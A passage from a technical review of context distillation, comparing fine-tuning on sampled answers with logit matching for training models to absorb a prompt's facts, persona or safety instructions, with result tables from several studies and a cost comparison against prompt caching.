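| New York Times | 38.2 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| Reddit | 20.8 | 69.8 | 79.5 | 84.3 |

Fine-tuning recovered 74% to 82% of the gap, and logit matching recovered 88% to 92%. Logit matching also outperformed fine-tuning with two Qwen2.5 models, of 3 and 14 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the Llama student scored 70.0% with logit matching and 63.3% with fine-tuning.

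Kujanpää and colleagues then varied the number of training questions on the New York Times articles.

| Training questions per test question | Fine-tuning | Logit matching |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.4 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 78.6 | 89.0 |
| 50 | 89.1 | 95.5 |
| 100 | 91.3 | 96.5 |
| 200 | 93.3 | 96.8 |

Logit matching scored 93.0% with 20 questions, and fine-tuning needed about ten times as many to match it. The ratio depends on the target score. Fine-tuning needed five times as many questions to match logit matching's 89.0%, and even with 200 questions it did not reach the 95.5% that logit matching achieved with 50. This fits the variance argument that the last small corrections take the most samples.

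The experiment varied the number of questions, not the number of answers to each question. Extra questions give the student more sampled tokens and also cover more of the facts in the documents, so a developer can't use the tenfold figure to decide how many answers to sample per question.

Logit matching was also faster, although each training step requires the teacher as well as the student to process the text. For this test, the researchers gave logit matching 30 questions per test question and fine-tuning 200, so that both would end at similar scores. After an hour, logit matching reached 87.8% and fine-tuning 78.1%. Logit matching passed 90% after about an hour and a half, and fine-tuning after two and a half hours.

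### How much of the gain comes from the probabilities

Kujanpää and colleagues trained the two methods on different answers, sampled at a temperature of 1.5 for logit matching, to get variety, and at 0.25 for fine-tuning, to avoid mistakes. They also divided both models' logits by 2 inside the logit-matching loss, which gives unlikely tokens more influence. They varied these settings to see whether they explained the result. The table shows averages over the four collections.

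| Method | Sampling temperature | Temperature in the loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit matching, forward KL | 1.5 | 2 | 88.4% |
| Logit matching, forward KL | 0.25 | 2 | 87.3% |
| Logit matching, forward KL | 1.5 | 1 | 86.8% |
| Logit matching, reverse KL | 1.5 | 1 | 81.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.25 | | 80.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 1.5 | | 78.3% |

When both methods used answers sampled at the same temperature, logit matching with forward KL still led fine-tuning by 6.6 points at 0.25 and 8.5 points at 1.5, so most of its advantage came from the loss. The table has no fine-tuning run at a temperature of 1, where the two losses share an optimum. That run might have beaten the fine-tuning runs at 0.25 and 1.5, though those two differ by only 2.4 points.

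The student trained with reverse KL on the teacher's full distributions scored about the same as one trained on single tokens, so access to the teacher's probabilities is not enough to improve the score. The answer to a question about an unfamiliar document often depends on a token that the student gives a very low probability, and reverse KL barely raises that probability, as with "Aye" in the tea example.

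Better answers can also make up for a weaker training signal, at least for a small student. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on its own answers, fine-tuning gave an average of 72.5% and logit matching gave 79.2%. Fine-tuning on answers from the 14-billion-parameter model gave 78.7%, so better answers helped almost as much as switching to logit matching. Larger students showed no comparable gain. With either loss, Llama-3-8B did about as well or slightly worse when trained on answers from 70- and 72-billion-parameter models instead of its own. Kujanpää and colleagues suspect that part of its training went into imitating the larger model's style.

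Fine-tuning also did more damage to other knowledge. On six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the original Llama model averaged 38.3%. The average fell to 34.0% after logit matching and to 31.9% after fine-tuning. A typical training answer suggests why. After logit matching, one student answered a test question with "According to the text, Faust became the CEO of Eaton Vance in 2007." Only the year carries the new fact. Logit matching leaves the other words alone if the student already predicts them as the teacher does, while fine-tuning keeps pushing each prediction towards the sampled word. (The student had no text to refer to. It had copied the opening from a teacher that did.)

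The researchers reduced the damage by mixing in an equal amount of ordinary chat data and training the student to match the original model on it. The MMLU-Pro average was then 37.2%, and scores on the four collections changed little.

### Do other experiments agree?

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, compared sampled-output fine-tuning with logit matching on identical synthetic conversations about long documents. The student's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts a small set of stored values that the model loads before each request, like those that prompt caching saves for a real prompt. One task was to translate Kalamang, a language with few written texts, using a grammar book. Logit matching scored about 33 out of 100, compared with 24.9 for fine-tuning. On questions about patient records, logit matching reached 51.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for fine-tuning.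 They add that scores were still rising with more training, so fine-tuning might have closed the gap if trained for longer.

In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) found that logit matching also beat fine-tuning for storing a document's knowledge in a LoRA adapter. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a network that reads a document and directly produces an adapter for it. Partway through training, the version trained with logit matching scored 0.819 on questions about short passages, compared with 0.763 for the version trained on single tokens.

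In the exception, *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) trained a separate student on each of 20 research papers and 20 biomedical articles, with roughly 600 to 1,300 training questions per document. They scored answers about the papers by word overlap with a reference answer, and answers about the articles by the rank of the first correct answer. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

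| Model and documents | Fine-tuning, fixed answers | Logit matching, fixed answers | Logit matching, fresh answers | On-policy, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, papers | 0.485 | 0.442 | 0.515 | 0.390 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, articles | 0.446 | 0.399 | 0.464 | 0.324 |
| Qwen3-8B, papers | 0.373 | 0.409 | 0.430 | 0.302 |
| Qwen3-8B, articles | 0.373 | 0.391 | 0.413 | 0.276 |

With a fixed set of answers, fine-tuning did better than logit matching on Llama but did worse on Qwen. Logit matching beat fine-tuning in all four rows only when the teacher generated new answers throughout training. Part of that gain may come from the sampling temperature, because the fixed answers were the teacher's most probable ones and the new answers were sampled at temperature 1.

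The length of training also affected which method scored higher. On the biomedical articles, the fine-tuned Llama student's score fell from 0.466 after five passes through the data to 0.444 after fifteen, while the score of the student trained on fresh answers rose from 0.418 to 0.477. A developer with little time for training would have done better with fine-tuning, which is the opposite of what Kujanpää and colleagues found in their timed test. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the number of documents per student and the temperature used to sample answers. Cho and colleagues note that tuning each method separately might change the ranking.

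The on-policy column is relevant to the claim that who writes the training text matters most. On-policy training came last in every row, but mainly because it used reverse KL. With Llama on the biomedical articles, reverse KL scores stayed between 0.309 and 0.324 whether the student, the teacher or a mixture of the two wrote the text. With forward KL, training on the student's text scored 0.450 and training on the teacher's scored 0.464.

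Who writes the training text matters more when the fact is long. Cho and colleagues showed this by teaching a small model random codes. Suppose the code is ABCD and the student, which has never seen it, writes its own training text and starts with X. The teacher then predicts what follows X, so the student gets no training on what comes after A until it has learned to write A. Students trained with forward KL on text containing the correct code learned codes of up to 128 tokens, but students trained on their own text failed on most codes longer than a few dozen tokens.

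### Samples per input

A developer can collect more data by sampling several answers to the same question or asking more kinds of questions. Logit matching can make many of the repeated answers unnecessary.

Suppose the ship's cook opens 2% of his answers about tea with "Avast". With logit matching, a single example gives the student this figure exactly. With fine-tuning, the student learns it only from how often "Avast" turns up in the sampled answers. The chance that it never appears in 100 answers is

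0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13,

or 13%. A developer would need 149 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Even then, the student would have only a rough idea of the rate. In 100 answers, the expected count is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.4, so counts of 1 or 3 are both common.

Snell and colleagues built their soft labels from 100 tokens sampled at each position, so a token with a probability of 2% would also be missing from about 13% of these labels. Their samples take much less computation than whole answers, though. Once the teacher has computed its distribution at a position, drawing 100 tokens from it takes almost no further computation, whereas the teacher has to generate each of 100 answers separately.

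In practice, fine-tuning doesn't need 100 answers to every question, because the student can combine what it learns from different questions. If the cook says "Avast" at the same rate whatever the subject, the student can learn that rate as well from 100 answers about 100 subjects as from 100 answers about tea. A fact such as the year Faust became CEO, however, appears only in answers about Faust, so if the year is badly sampled, answers about other people don't help correct it.

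Soft labels can also reduce the amount of training data needed outside language tasks. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained image classifiers on the predictions of larger ones and found that the students needed less data only when those predictions included probabilities for the wrong classes, not just the teacher's top label.

### Coverage of inputs

No number of probabilities can replace a missing kind of question. Let S be the set of prefixes in the training data. The logit-matching loss is a sum over those prefixes:

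L = Σ (over s in S) KL( p(· | c, s) ‖ q(· | s) ).

A student has zero loss if it agrees with the teacher on every prefix in S, whatever it does on other prefixes. Suppose that, according to the cook's prompt, he never discusses the captain's illness, and all the training questions are about food. One student might learn to avoid the subject and another might talk about it freely, both with zero loss. The teacher's probabilities after a question about tea give almost no information about how it would answer a question about the captain.

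For the student to learn to refuse to discuss the captain, something in the training data has to bring up the captain. The network that recognised threes without having seen any could learn about them from images of other digits because "3" was one of ten possible answers, and the teacher gave it a probability for every image. A refusal is a sequence of many tokens, and its probability after a question about tea is close to zero.

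Snell and colleagues showed that a student can learn the wrong lesson from a narrow set of inputs. They numbered four classification tasks and trained a student to perform the task whose number appeared in its input. The teacher saw the task's full instructions instead of its number. They then reassigned the numbers and trained the student again.

In one version, each number appeared only with inputs typical of its own task. If one task is to judge the sentiment of film reviews and another is to pick out news articles about sport, the student can judge sentiment whenever the input is a review, without using the number. In the other version, every number appeared with inputs from all four tasks. The researchers measured accuracy with the correct number, which should be high, and with a wrong number, which should be low.

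| | Correct number | Wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 49 | 48 |
| Trained on each task's own inputs | 68 | 61 |
| Trained on mixed inputs | 70 | 16 |

The two trained students look almost the same when given the correct number, but testing them with the wrong number shows that the first student made little use of it. Both students were trained on soft labels, so the extra information in soft labels did not prevent this error. A test set with the same gap as the training set would not have revealed it.

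Coverage also had a large effect in the document experiments. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared conversations that all started from one general request with ones that started from five types of request, such as summaries, questions and creative tasks. Variety raised the Kalamang score from 24.1 to 32.0, about as much as the switch to logit matching did. It added about 5 points on the patient records and nothing on a set of research papers, where most test questions asked for simple facts.

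Some questions are more useful for training than others. Kujanpää and colleagues took answers written by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and sorted them by how much the document changed the teacher's predictions, measured by the KL between the teacher and the untrained student. They trained a separate student on each fifth of the data. The student trained on the fifth with the smallest change had an average score of 62.9%, compared with 78.1% for the second-highest fifth and 75.6% for the highest. A developer can compute this KL before training and use it to discard questions on which the prompt has little effect.

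### From facts to style and values

A style instruction may need fewer examples than a set of facts because it affects nearly every answer. This is also why Bhargava and colleagues could train a gloomy persona into a model using unrelated questions. Snell and colleagues have some evidence from experiments of similar size, which normally used one pass through 4,096 examples.

In the style test, the teacher had an instruction to end film reviews on a positive note. The student's average sentiment score rose from 0.24 to 0.96, slightly above the teacher's. The student learned a neutral instruction less well, scoring 0.34 against the teacher's 0.54. For ten language tasks, the teacher saw a task description with worked examples, while the student saw only the input. The student's score for word overlap with reference answers rose from 9.0 to 34.7, closing 75% of the gap to the teacher's 43.4.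 These tests did not include plain fine-tuning on sampled answers, so they show what a few thousand examples can achieve with soft labels, but not how much data the soft labels saved.

The tenfold saving may well be smaller for a persona. Each answer from the ship's cook contains dozens of words in his voice, so the student can soon learn that voice well even from one sampled token at each position. Much of the noise that hurts fine-tuning on facts also comes from the wording around the fact, and for a persona that wording is what the student is supposed to learn.

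However, the tests on facts could miss a benefit that matters more for style, because they measure only whether an answer is right. If the teacher uses "aye" in 60% of its answers and the student uses it in 90%, that is an error no question about a document would detect. Training on the teacher's exact probabilities helps most with this kind of error, especially if the developer samples at a low temperature to avoid mistakes, as Kujanpää and colleagues did for fine-tuning.

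Values prompts probably fall between the two. A general instruction to be honest or kind affects many answers, as a voice does. A rule about a rare situation is more like a fact because it applies to only a few questions, and a long constitution may contain many such rules. For these, logit matching should extract more information from each relevant question, but the developer still has to include one in the training data.

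## How closely the student matches the prompted model

Researchers check a student against the prompted model in four ways. Most often, they compare the student's task scores without the prompt to the original model's scores with it. A finer check computes the KL divergence between the two models' token distributions on inputs outside the training data. Researchers can also compare whole responses or conversations, where small differences add up. Finally, they can give the student another prompt, such as the one that training was meant to replace, and see how it responds.

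A student that matched the teacher after every possible prefix would pass all four checks, since a further prompt is only another prefix. Real students match the teacher after only some prefixes, so they can pass some checks and fail others.

### The gap recovered in three cases

The gap recovered turns task scores into a single number. The table gives it for three experiments from earlier sections and for one repetition.

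| Experiment | Original, no prompt | Original, with prompt | Student | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues, task instructions (word overlap) | 9.0 | 43.4 | 34.7 | 0.75 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, two news items (% correct) | 5 | 80 | 77.5 | 0.97 |
| Ye and colleagues, medical prompt, Llama-3.1-8B (% correct) | 68.4 | 72.2 | 76.7 | 2.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, same prompt and model (% correct) | 65.8 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 0.84 |

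For the medical prompt, Ye and colleagues' scores give (76.7 − 68.4) / (72.2 − 68.4) = 8.3 / 3.8, or about 2.2. A value above 1 means that the student outscored the prompted model, so it isn't an exact copy. Here the student scored 4.5 percentage points higher, so it must have answered at least 4.5% of the questions differently. A value of 1 doesn't prove that the student is a good copy, because two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly.

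The last row shows how easily the ratio can change. Wang and colleagues took the prompt, data and code from Ye and colleagues, and their student scored almost the same. But their original model scored 7 points higher with the prompt, so the gap recovered fell from 2.2 to 0.84. The difference probably lies in how the two groups tested the models. For Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues' medical prompt was just "You are a helpful assistant." It raised the score only from 71.2% to 71.4%, so the student's 69.3% gives a gap recovered of −9.5, which is almost useless for judging the student.

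A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the contents of the teacher's prompt. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, trained Qwen3 models to answer mathematics problems directly, using a teacher that saw the full solutions and ran in "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. When they tested the students in thinking mode, average accuracy had risen from 53.5% to 56.2%. When they removed the solutions from the teacher's prompt, accuracy still rose to 55.4%, so most of the gain came from the difference in mode between teacher and student.

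### Why a small average divergence can hide a large error

Token KL doesn't depend on correct answers, so it can detect differences in style that a test of facts would miss. But researchers usually report its average over all tokens, and a prompt changes some tokens far more than others.

Students with the same average KL can behave very differently. Suppose the teacher is prompted to play a ship's cook who must never discuss the captain's illness, and a passenger asks about it. Two students each answer in 100 tokens, with an average forward KL of 0.02 nats per token. The first is slightly off at every token, for example giving a word a probability of 0.5 where the teacher gives it 0.6. The second matches the teacher exactly at 99 tokens, but begins a refusal with a probability of only 0.10 where the teacher's is 0.95, which adds about 2 nats to the total KL. The first student sounds a little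 less like the cook, while the second usually tells the passenger about the illness.

Real prompts also concentrate their effect on a few tokens. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a prompt that encouraged them to refuse harmful requests. About 8% of the tokens accounted for more than 80% of the KL between the prompted and unprompted models. At 71% of those tokens, the change in the most probable next word had nothing to do with safety. For example, it involved punctuation or function words, or the models preferred the same word with different confidence. Safety-related changes, such as "But" or "Wait" in place of "The", occurred at only about 2% of all tokens.

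Training on only those tokens gave safer models than training on every token and damaged reasoning less, although the method also limited how much text the student wrote during training. *TIP* (2026) similarly finds that training on fewer than 10% of tokens can nearly match training on all of them, if the chosen tokens are those where the student is confident but disagrees with the teacher.

*EOPSA*'s distinction between safety and style suits a safety prompt, but with a persona prompt, the developer would want many of the changes that Liu and colleagues discard.

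*KVSculpt* (2026) reports that KL is even more concentrated with a different technique, which compresses the model's stored computation on a long context. On the hardest text, 5 of 128 tokens contained 82% of the total KL. The average per token was 0.117 nats and the maximum was 7.17, so one token accounted for almost half the total. Such tokens tend to come where the model has several plausible ways to continue, such as the start of a clause.

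This concentration also affects the choice between forward and reverse KL. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show that the two have nearly the same gradient when the student's distribution is close to the teacher's. In context distillation, the student starts as a copy of the teacher, so the distributions are already close at most tokens. The choice therefore matters mainly at the few tokens where the prompt changes the prediction.

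Even a complete record of token KL is a poor guide to whether training will help with a task. Li and colleagues found that the forward KL at the start of training did not predict whether scores would rise or fall. A developer checking a values prompt should therefore look at the average KL, the tokens with the highest KL, and whether the student refuses when it should.

### From tokens to whole conversations

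Pinsker's inequality, which Wang and colleagues use in their analysis, connects KL to behaviour. Let A be any event that depends on the response, such as a mention of the captain's illness. If P(A) and Q(A) are its probabilities under the teacher and the student, then

| P(A) − Q(A) | ≤ √( KL(P ‖ Q) / 2 ).

The KL in this bound is for the whole response. By the chain rule, it equals the sum of the token KLs on the teacher's text. In the example above, 100 tokens at 0.02 nats each add up to 2 nats. The bound is then √1, or 100 percentage points, which any change would satisfy. To guarantee that no behaviour changes by more than 10 points, the total would have to be at most 0.02 nats, or 0.0002 nats per token. For a conversation with ten such replies, the per-token KL would have to be ten times smaller. Actual changes are often much smaller than the bound, but a low average KL per token is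 weak evidence that two models will produce similar conversations.

How closely the student matches the teacher also depends on the text it is continuing. Liu and colleagues tested this by having one model finish a response the other had begun. The student was more likely to continue safely when the prompted teacher had written a longer safe opening. The teacher became less able to steer the response back to safety as the untrained student's opening grew longer. A test that starts from the teacher's text therefore makes the student look more faithful than it will be in use, where it continues its own text. A model prompted with a persona can also drift during a conversation, so the researcher must decide whether the student should match that drift.

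### What sampled text loses

With few samples, sampled-output fine-tuning tends to lose rare answers, such as the cook's occasional "Avast". The student can also lose the teacher's uncertainty, but only if the dataset is small enough for the student to memorise.

Zucchet and Linderman's main result helps to explain this. Suppose training with forward KL has reached an optimum. Multiplying all the student's logits by a number slightly above 1 should then leave the average loss unchanged. The gradient on each logit z(v) is q(v) − p(v), so the average of

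Σᵥ ( q(v) − p(v) ) z(v)

over all training positions must be zero. At any one position, log q(v) is z(v) minus a constant, so the condition can be written as

average of −Σᵥ q(v) log q(v) = average of −Σᵥ p(v) log q(v).

The left side is the student's entropy, and the right side is its cross-entropy loss. The loss equals the teacher's entropy plus the remaining forward KL, so a student that can't fully match the teacher ends up less certain than the teacher on average. The argument assumes that training can rescale the logits, which a small LoRA adapter may not allow exactly. Zucchet and Linderman confirmed the equality in the open OLMo 2 models, on the data each model had most recently trained on.

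With plenty of fresh text, the fine-tuned student's uncertainty should therefore be about right. Anshumann and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and found a calibration error of 0.3% when it trained on single next words and 0.2% when it trained on a teacher's full distributions. With many passes over a small dataset, the student instead memorises the stored answers, and its entropy on them falls towards zero along with the loss.

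Having the full distributions does not help if the teacher's confidence depends on something the student cannot know. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, examined on-policy methods in which the teacher sees a demonstration, feedback or a correct solution, and had the models state their confidence after each answer. On science questions, one method raised Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence from 0.90 to 0.97 and its accuracy from 31% to 49%. The gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 58.7 to 48.1 points, though the trained model was still far too confident. In all eight combinations of model, task and method, stated confidence rose and this gap shrank, so distillation did not create the overconfidence.

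This problem is smaller with a fixed prompt, because the student can learn the prompt's content and therefore why the teacher is confident. It can't do that when the teacher sees a different solution for every question.

### What truncation loses

Top-k truncation leaves the student overconfident if the loss ignores the probability of the tokens outside the top k. In Anshumann and colleagues' smaller experiment, the calibration error reached 10.6% with only the top 3 tokens.

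Their larger experiment shows why an agreement measure can miss this. They computed how often a standard procedure for combining two models would accept the student's proposed next token as consistent with the teacher's distribution.

| Training target | Tokens the teacher accepts | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Next word of the text, no teacher | 71.1% | 0.3% |
| Top 12 tokens | 73.0% | 4.7% |
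| Top 50 tokens | 73.1% | 1.8% |
| Full distribution | 73.4% | 0.2% |

The student trained on 12 tokens had nearly as good an acceptance rate as the one trained on the full distribution, but its calibration error was more than twenty times as large. It had learned which words the teacher preferred, but it exaggerated the strength of those preferences.

Pooling the remaining tokens into one category avoids part of this error, but it can change the student's entropy in other ways. In Zucchet and Linderman's experiments with a small artificial model, the effect depended on which model chose the k tokens. When the student chose them, pooling with a smaller k raised its entropy early in training, while rescaling the kept probabilities had little effect. When the teacher chose them, the pattern reversed. So a developer can't judge a truncated loss by k alone. Ye and colleagues, who use the student's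 top 256 tokens, describe ignoring the teacher's "long tail" as an advantage. That may be true for medical questions, but a character's rarer expressions are in that tail.

### What reverse KL loses

Reverse KL tends to make a student's outputs less varied. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, counted the tokens at which a model was uncertain (entropy of at least 1). On competition mathematics, these made up 18.5% of tokens in the teacher's responses but only 6.8% in the responses of a smaller student trained on-policy with reverse KL.

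Jin and colleagues then added forward KL at the tokens where the teacher was uncertain. For their largest student, average accuracy rose by 1.8 points, and the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct rose by 5.05 points. The larger gain over eight attempts suggests the student tried more varied solutions.

On-policy training usually comes with reverse KL, so either could have caused the loss of variety. Zucchet and Linderman separated the two effects by distilling larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion parameters. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model wrote the training text. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but the direction of the KL had two to three times as large an effect. Each result comes from a single run, though the pattern held for all three teachers.

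Updating the teacher during training makes the loss of variety worse. In another experiment by Zucchet and Linderman, the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's, and the teacher saw feedback on each question. With reverse KL, each drop in the student's entropy also lowered the teacher's, and the student's entropy collapsed. A frozen teacher breaks this loop because its weights don't follow the student's.

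Token entropy can miss a loss of variety, because a model can vary its wording and still give essentially the same answer each time. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, measured variety in whole answers. Their model had to find a path through a graph, where different valid paths passed through different categories of words, such as birds or fruits. The teacher saw one of the student's own correct answers as a demonstration. The trained student did well on its first attempt, but further attempts seldom solved new problems, and its paths covered fewer categories than those of models trained with reinforcement learning. Token entropy did not reveal this loss of variety. On a version of the task that required less common paths, the student failed completely.

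Part of the cause was specific to that design, in which common solutions were more likely to become demonstrations and the teacher then favoured answers that resembled them. A fixed persona prompt doesn't create this loop, but the experiment still shows why a developer should compare whole answers as well as token probabilities.

### When the prompt comes back

Wang and colleagues tested how a student responds when it receives the original prompt again. They used Ye and colleagues' on-policy method in 14 configurations. The prompts were medical and safety prompts, hints for two text games, and general advice for solving math problems. In the table, "overturned" is the share of questions or games the student got right without the prompt but wrong with it. The last column shows this share after training with the remedy described below. All figures are percentages.

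| Task and student | Original, with prompt | Student, no prompt | Student, prompt restored | Overturned | Overturned after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 10.8 | 4.0 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 | 1.6 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Medical, Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 69.3 | 70.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5 | 75.3 | 74.2 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
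| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 74.1 | 73.8 | 77.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 75.7 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Safety, Qwen3-8B | 79.9 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 43.0 | 51.8 | 40.6 | 22.1 | 8.1 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-4B | 75.8 | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 | 19.7 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-1.7B (4B teacher) | 27.3 | 51.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 | 2.4 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B (4B teacher) | 10.9 | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
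| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 78.9 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 7.1 | 7.5 |

Wang and colleagues count 8 of the 14 configurations in which restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and overturned many correct answers. Accuracy fell by more than a point in seven of them. The eighth appears to be mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, where 15.9% of correct answers became wrong but accuracy barely changed because other answers improved. The prompt still helped in most of the remaining configurations, which suggests that the student had not fully absorbed it.

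On the medical and safety tests, the models always gave their most probable answer, so restoring the prompt must have caused each change. In the games and mathematics, the models sampled their answers, so some results would have changed between two runs with the same input. The Frozen Lake student won 63.8% of its games without the prompt and 52.6% with it restored, and 41.2% of its earlier wins became losses. If the two sets of results had been unrelated, 47.4% of those wins would have become losses, so the fall in the win rate is better evidence of harm than the share of wins lost. Wang and colleagues trained each student only once, so the drops of one or two points are uncertain.

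They attribute the problem to the loss, which compares the teacher with the student only when the student has no prompt. The same weights also determine what the student does with the prompt, but nothing in training checks that behaviour. Their remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a term that does:

L = L(on-policy) + β Σₜ KL( q̄(· | sₜ) ‖ q(· | c, sₜ) ).

Here q(· | c, sₜ) is the student with the prompt and q̄(· | sₜ) is the student without it. The bar means the unprompted distribution is fixed during training, so the extra term can only pull the prompted behaviour towards the unprompted one. The weight β was 0.5 in most configurations. The term reuses the text the student has already written and needs one more pass through the model per training step.

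Anchoring reduced the share of overturned answers in 12 of 14 configurations, by 7.2 points on average. For Llama-3.2-3B on the medical test, anchoring raised accuracy from 65.3% to 75.3% when the prompt was restored and left accuracy without the prompt about the same. The clearest exception was the small Frozen Lake student, which had still benefited from the prompt. Anchoring cut its win rate with the prompt from 86.5% to 70.1%.

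Wang and colleagues also tried matching the student to the teacher both with and without the prompt. On the medical test with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with the prompt fell to about 66% early in training before it recovered, and the student learned more slowly. Anchoring worked better there, but it trains the student to match itself rather than the teacher. A student could satisfy the extra term by ignoring the prompt, which is harmful only when the prompt contains something the weights don't.

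### Why re-prompting helped in Prompt Baking

By contrast, Bhargava and colleagues reported that their re-prompted models often beat the original model with the same prompt, by 0.7 points on ASDiv and by more on several instruction prompts.

Wang and colleagues compared the re-prompted student with the same student without the prompt, while Bhargava and colleagues compared theirs with the original prompted model. This difference does not explain the conflict. In the table above, the re-prompted student scored below the original prompted model in 10 of the 12 configurations where the teacher and student started as the same model.

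The kind of prompt may explain part of the difference. If the instruction is to always sound sad, sadder responses score higher, so adding the prompt to a model that already sounds sad can raise its score. Strengthening the effect of a medical prompt for careful analysis does not necessarily produce more correct answers.

Training also differed. Bhargava and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter, used forward KL on the teacher's text, and often finished within five minutes. Wang and colleagues updated all the weights, used reverse KL on the student's text, and trained for 90 or 100 steps. In their runs without the remedy, the students did worse with the prompt than without it only later in training. A short run with an adapter may change the model too little to disturb how it responds to prompts. The training questions may also matter. For instructions, Bhargava and colleagues used general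 questions unrelated to the prompt, while Wang and colleagues used questions from the task itself, which could tie the new behaviour more closely to inputs without a prompt.

Neither group varied these factors one at a time. Stopping Wang and colleagues' training at different points, with and without an adapter, would test two of the most likely explanations.

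## What removing the prompt saves, and what training costs

Removing the prompt saves the same computation whichever loss trained the student, because either way the model stays the same size and processes fewer tokens. The methods differ in what training requires and in how much of the prompted behaviour the student retains.

The exception is the length of the replies, because every token a model writes takes computation. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) reports that a model with trained stored values wrote 34% less on long reasoning tasks than a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning. On one mathematics benchmark, Zhao and colleagues' student wrote about 6,000 more tokens per answer after training with reverse KL than with forward KL. For an eight-billion-parameter model, writing those extra tokens would take about as much computation as reading a 6,000-token prompt.

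### An early estimate

In *Prompt Injection*, Choi, Jo and colleagues (2022) argued for distilling prompts to save computation. (The name now usually refers to an attack that hides instructions in a model's input.) They used T5, an older model that reads up to 512 tokens at a time, and assumed that a new prompt comes with no example conversations. They therefore trained a generator on other prompts of the same kind, such as personas paired with the messages people had sent them. Given a new persona, the generator wrote likely user messages, which Choi and colleagues then used for up to 80 steps of logit matching.

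For comparison, Choi and colleagues trained other students on the text of the prompt with some words masked. The table gives perplexity for PERSONA-CHAT, a collection of conversations between people playing assigned characters, and accuracy in percent for the other rows. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Task | No prompt | With prompt | Trained on the prompt's text | Distilled | Gap recovered by distillation |
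|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSONA-CHAT | 11.01 | 8.83 | 10.85 | 9.82 | 0.55 |
| Spider (writing database queries) | 14.5 | 57.9 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 0.51 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 44.0 | 63.6 | 54.5 | 63.3 | 0.98 |
| RTE (whether one sentence implies another) | 64.2 | 67.9 | 67.7 | 64.5 | 0.08 |
| COPA (the likelier cause or effect) | 60.0 | 67.3 | 64.8 | 62.0 | 0.27 |

Distillation recovered only about half of the gap for personas and database descriptions. On RTE and COPA it did worse than training on the prompt's text. Choi and colleagues blame the generator, which wrote poor inputs for tasks whose inputs contain several complex sentences. Distillation was also handicapped on the persona and database tasks because the teacher had been fine-tuned with prompts and the student without them, so their weights differed.

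Removing a 512-token prompt cut the model's operations to about a tenth and made it run almost twice as fast. Removing a 4,096-token prompt cut them to about one-eightieth and made it run ten times as fast. The best-known figure, a 280-fold saving, is an extrapolation to 14,336 tokens, a length at which the processor ran out of memory.

That figure matches an experiment in which Choi and colleagues distilled a Wikipedia article about Elon Musk that was over 13,000 tokens long, but their only evidence of quality for it is one conversation they picked. They did measure quality for the PERSONA-CHAT descriptions, but these average 60 tokens, so removing one saves far less. They acknowledge that they did not study the cost of training or of storing a separate model for each prompt.

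### What prompt caching changes

The 280-fold figure and the 11-fold saving in tokens that Snell and colleagues reported both assume that the model rereads the prompt for every request. Prompt caching avoids most of this rereading. As a model reads, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and uses them when it processes later tokens. OpenAI stores these for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another request starts with exactly the same text.

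Most current language models can reuse a prompt's keys and values because each token attends only to earlier ones, so the user's message after the prompt doesn't change them. In T5's encoder, tokens also attend to later ones, so the computation on a prompt changes with each message. Choi and colleagues therefore had no equally simple way to reuse it.

OpenAI's *Prompt Caching in the API* announced a 50% discount on reused tokens for GPT-4o-generation models. By late 2026 the discounts were much larger. The table gives prices as multiples of the normal input price. OpenAI's terms are for GPT-5.6 and later models, and Anthropic's are from its *Prompt caching*.

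| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a cached token | 0.1 or 0.05, depending on the model | 0.1, 0.05 or 0.025, depending on the model |
| Storing a token, shorter lifetime | 1.25 for 30 minutes | 1.25 for 5 minutes |
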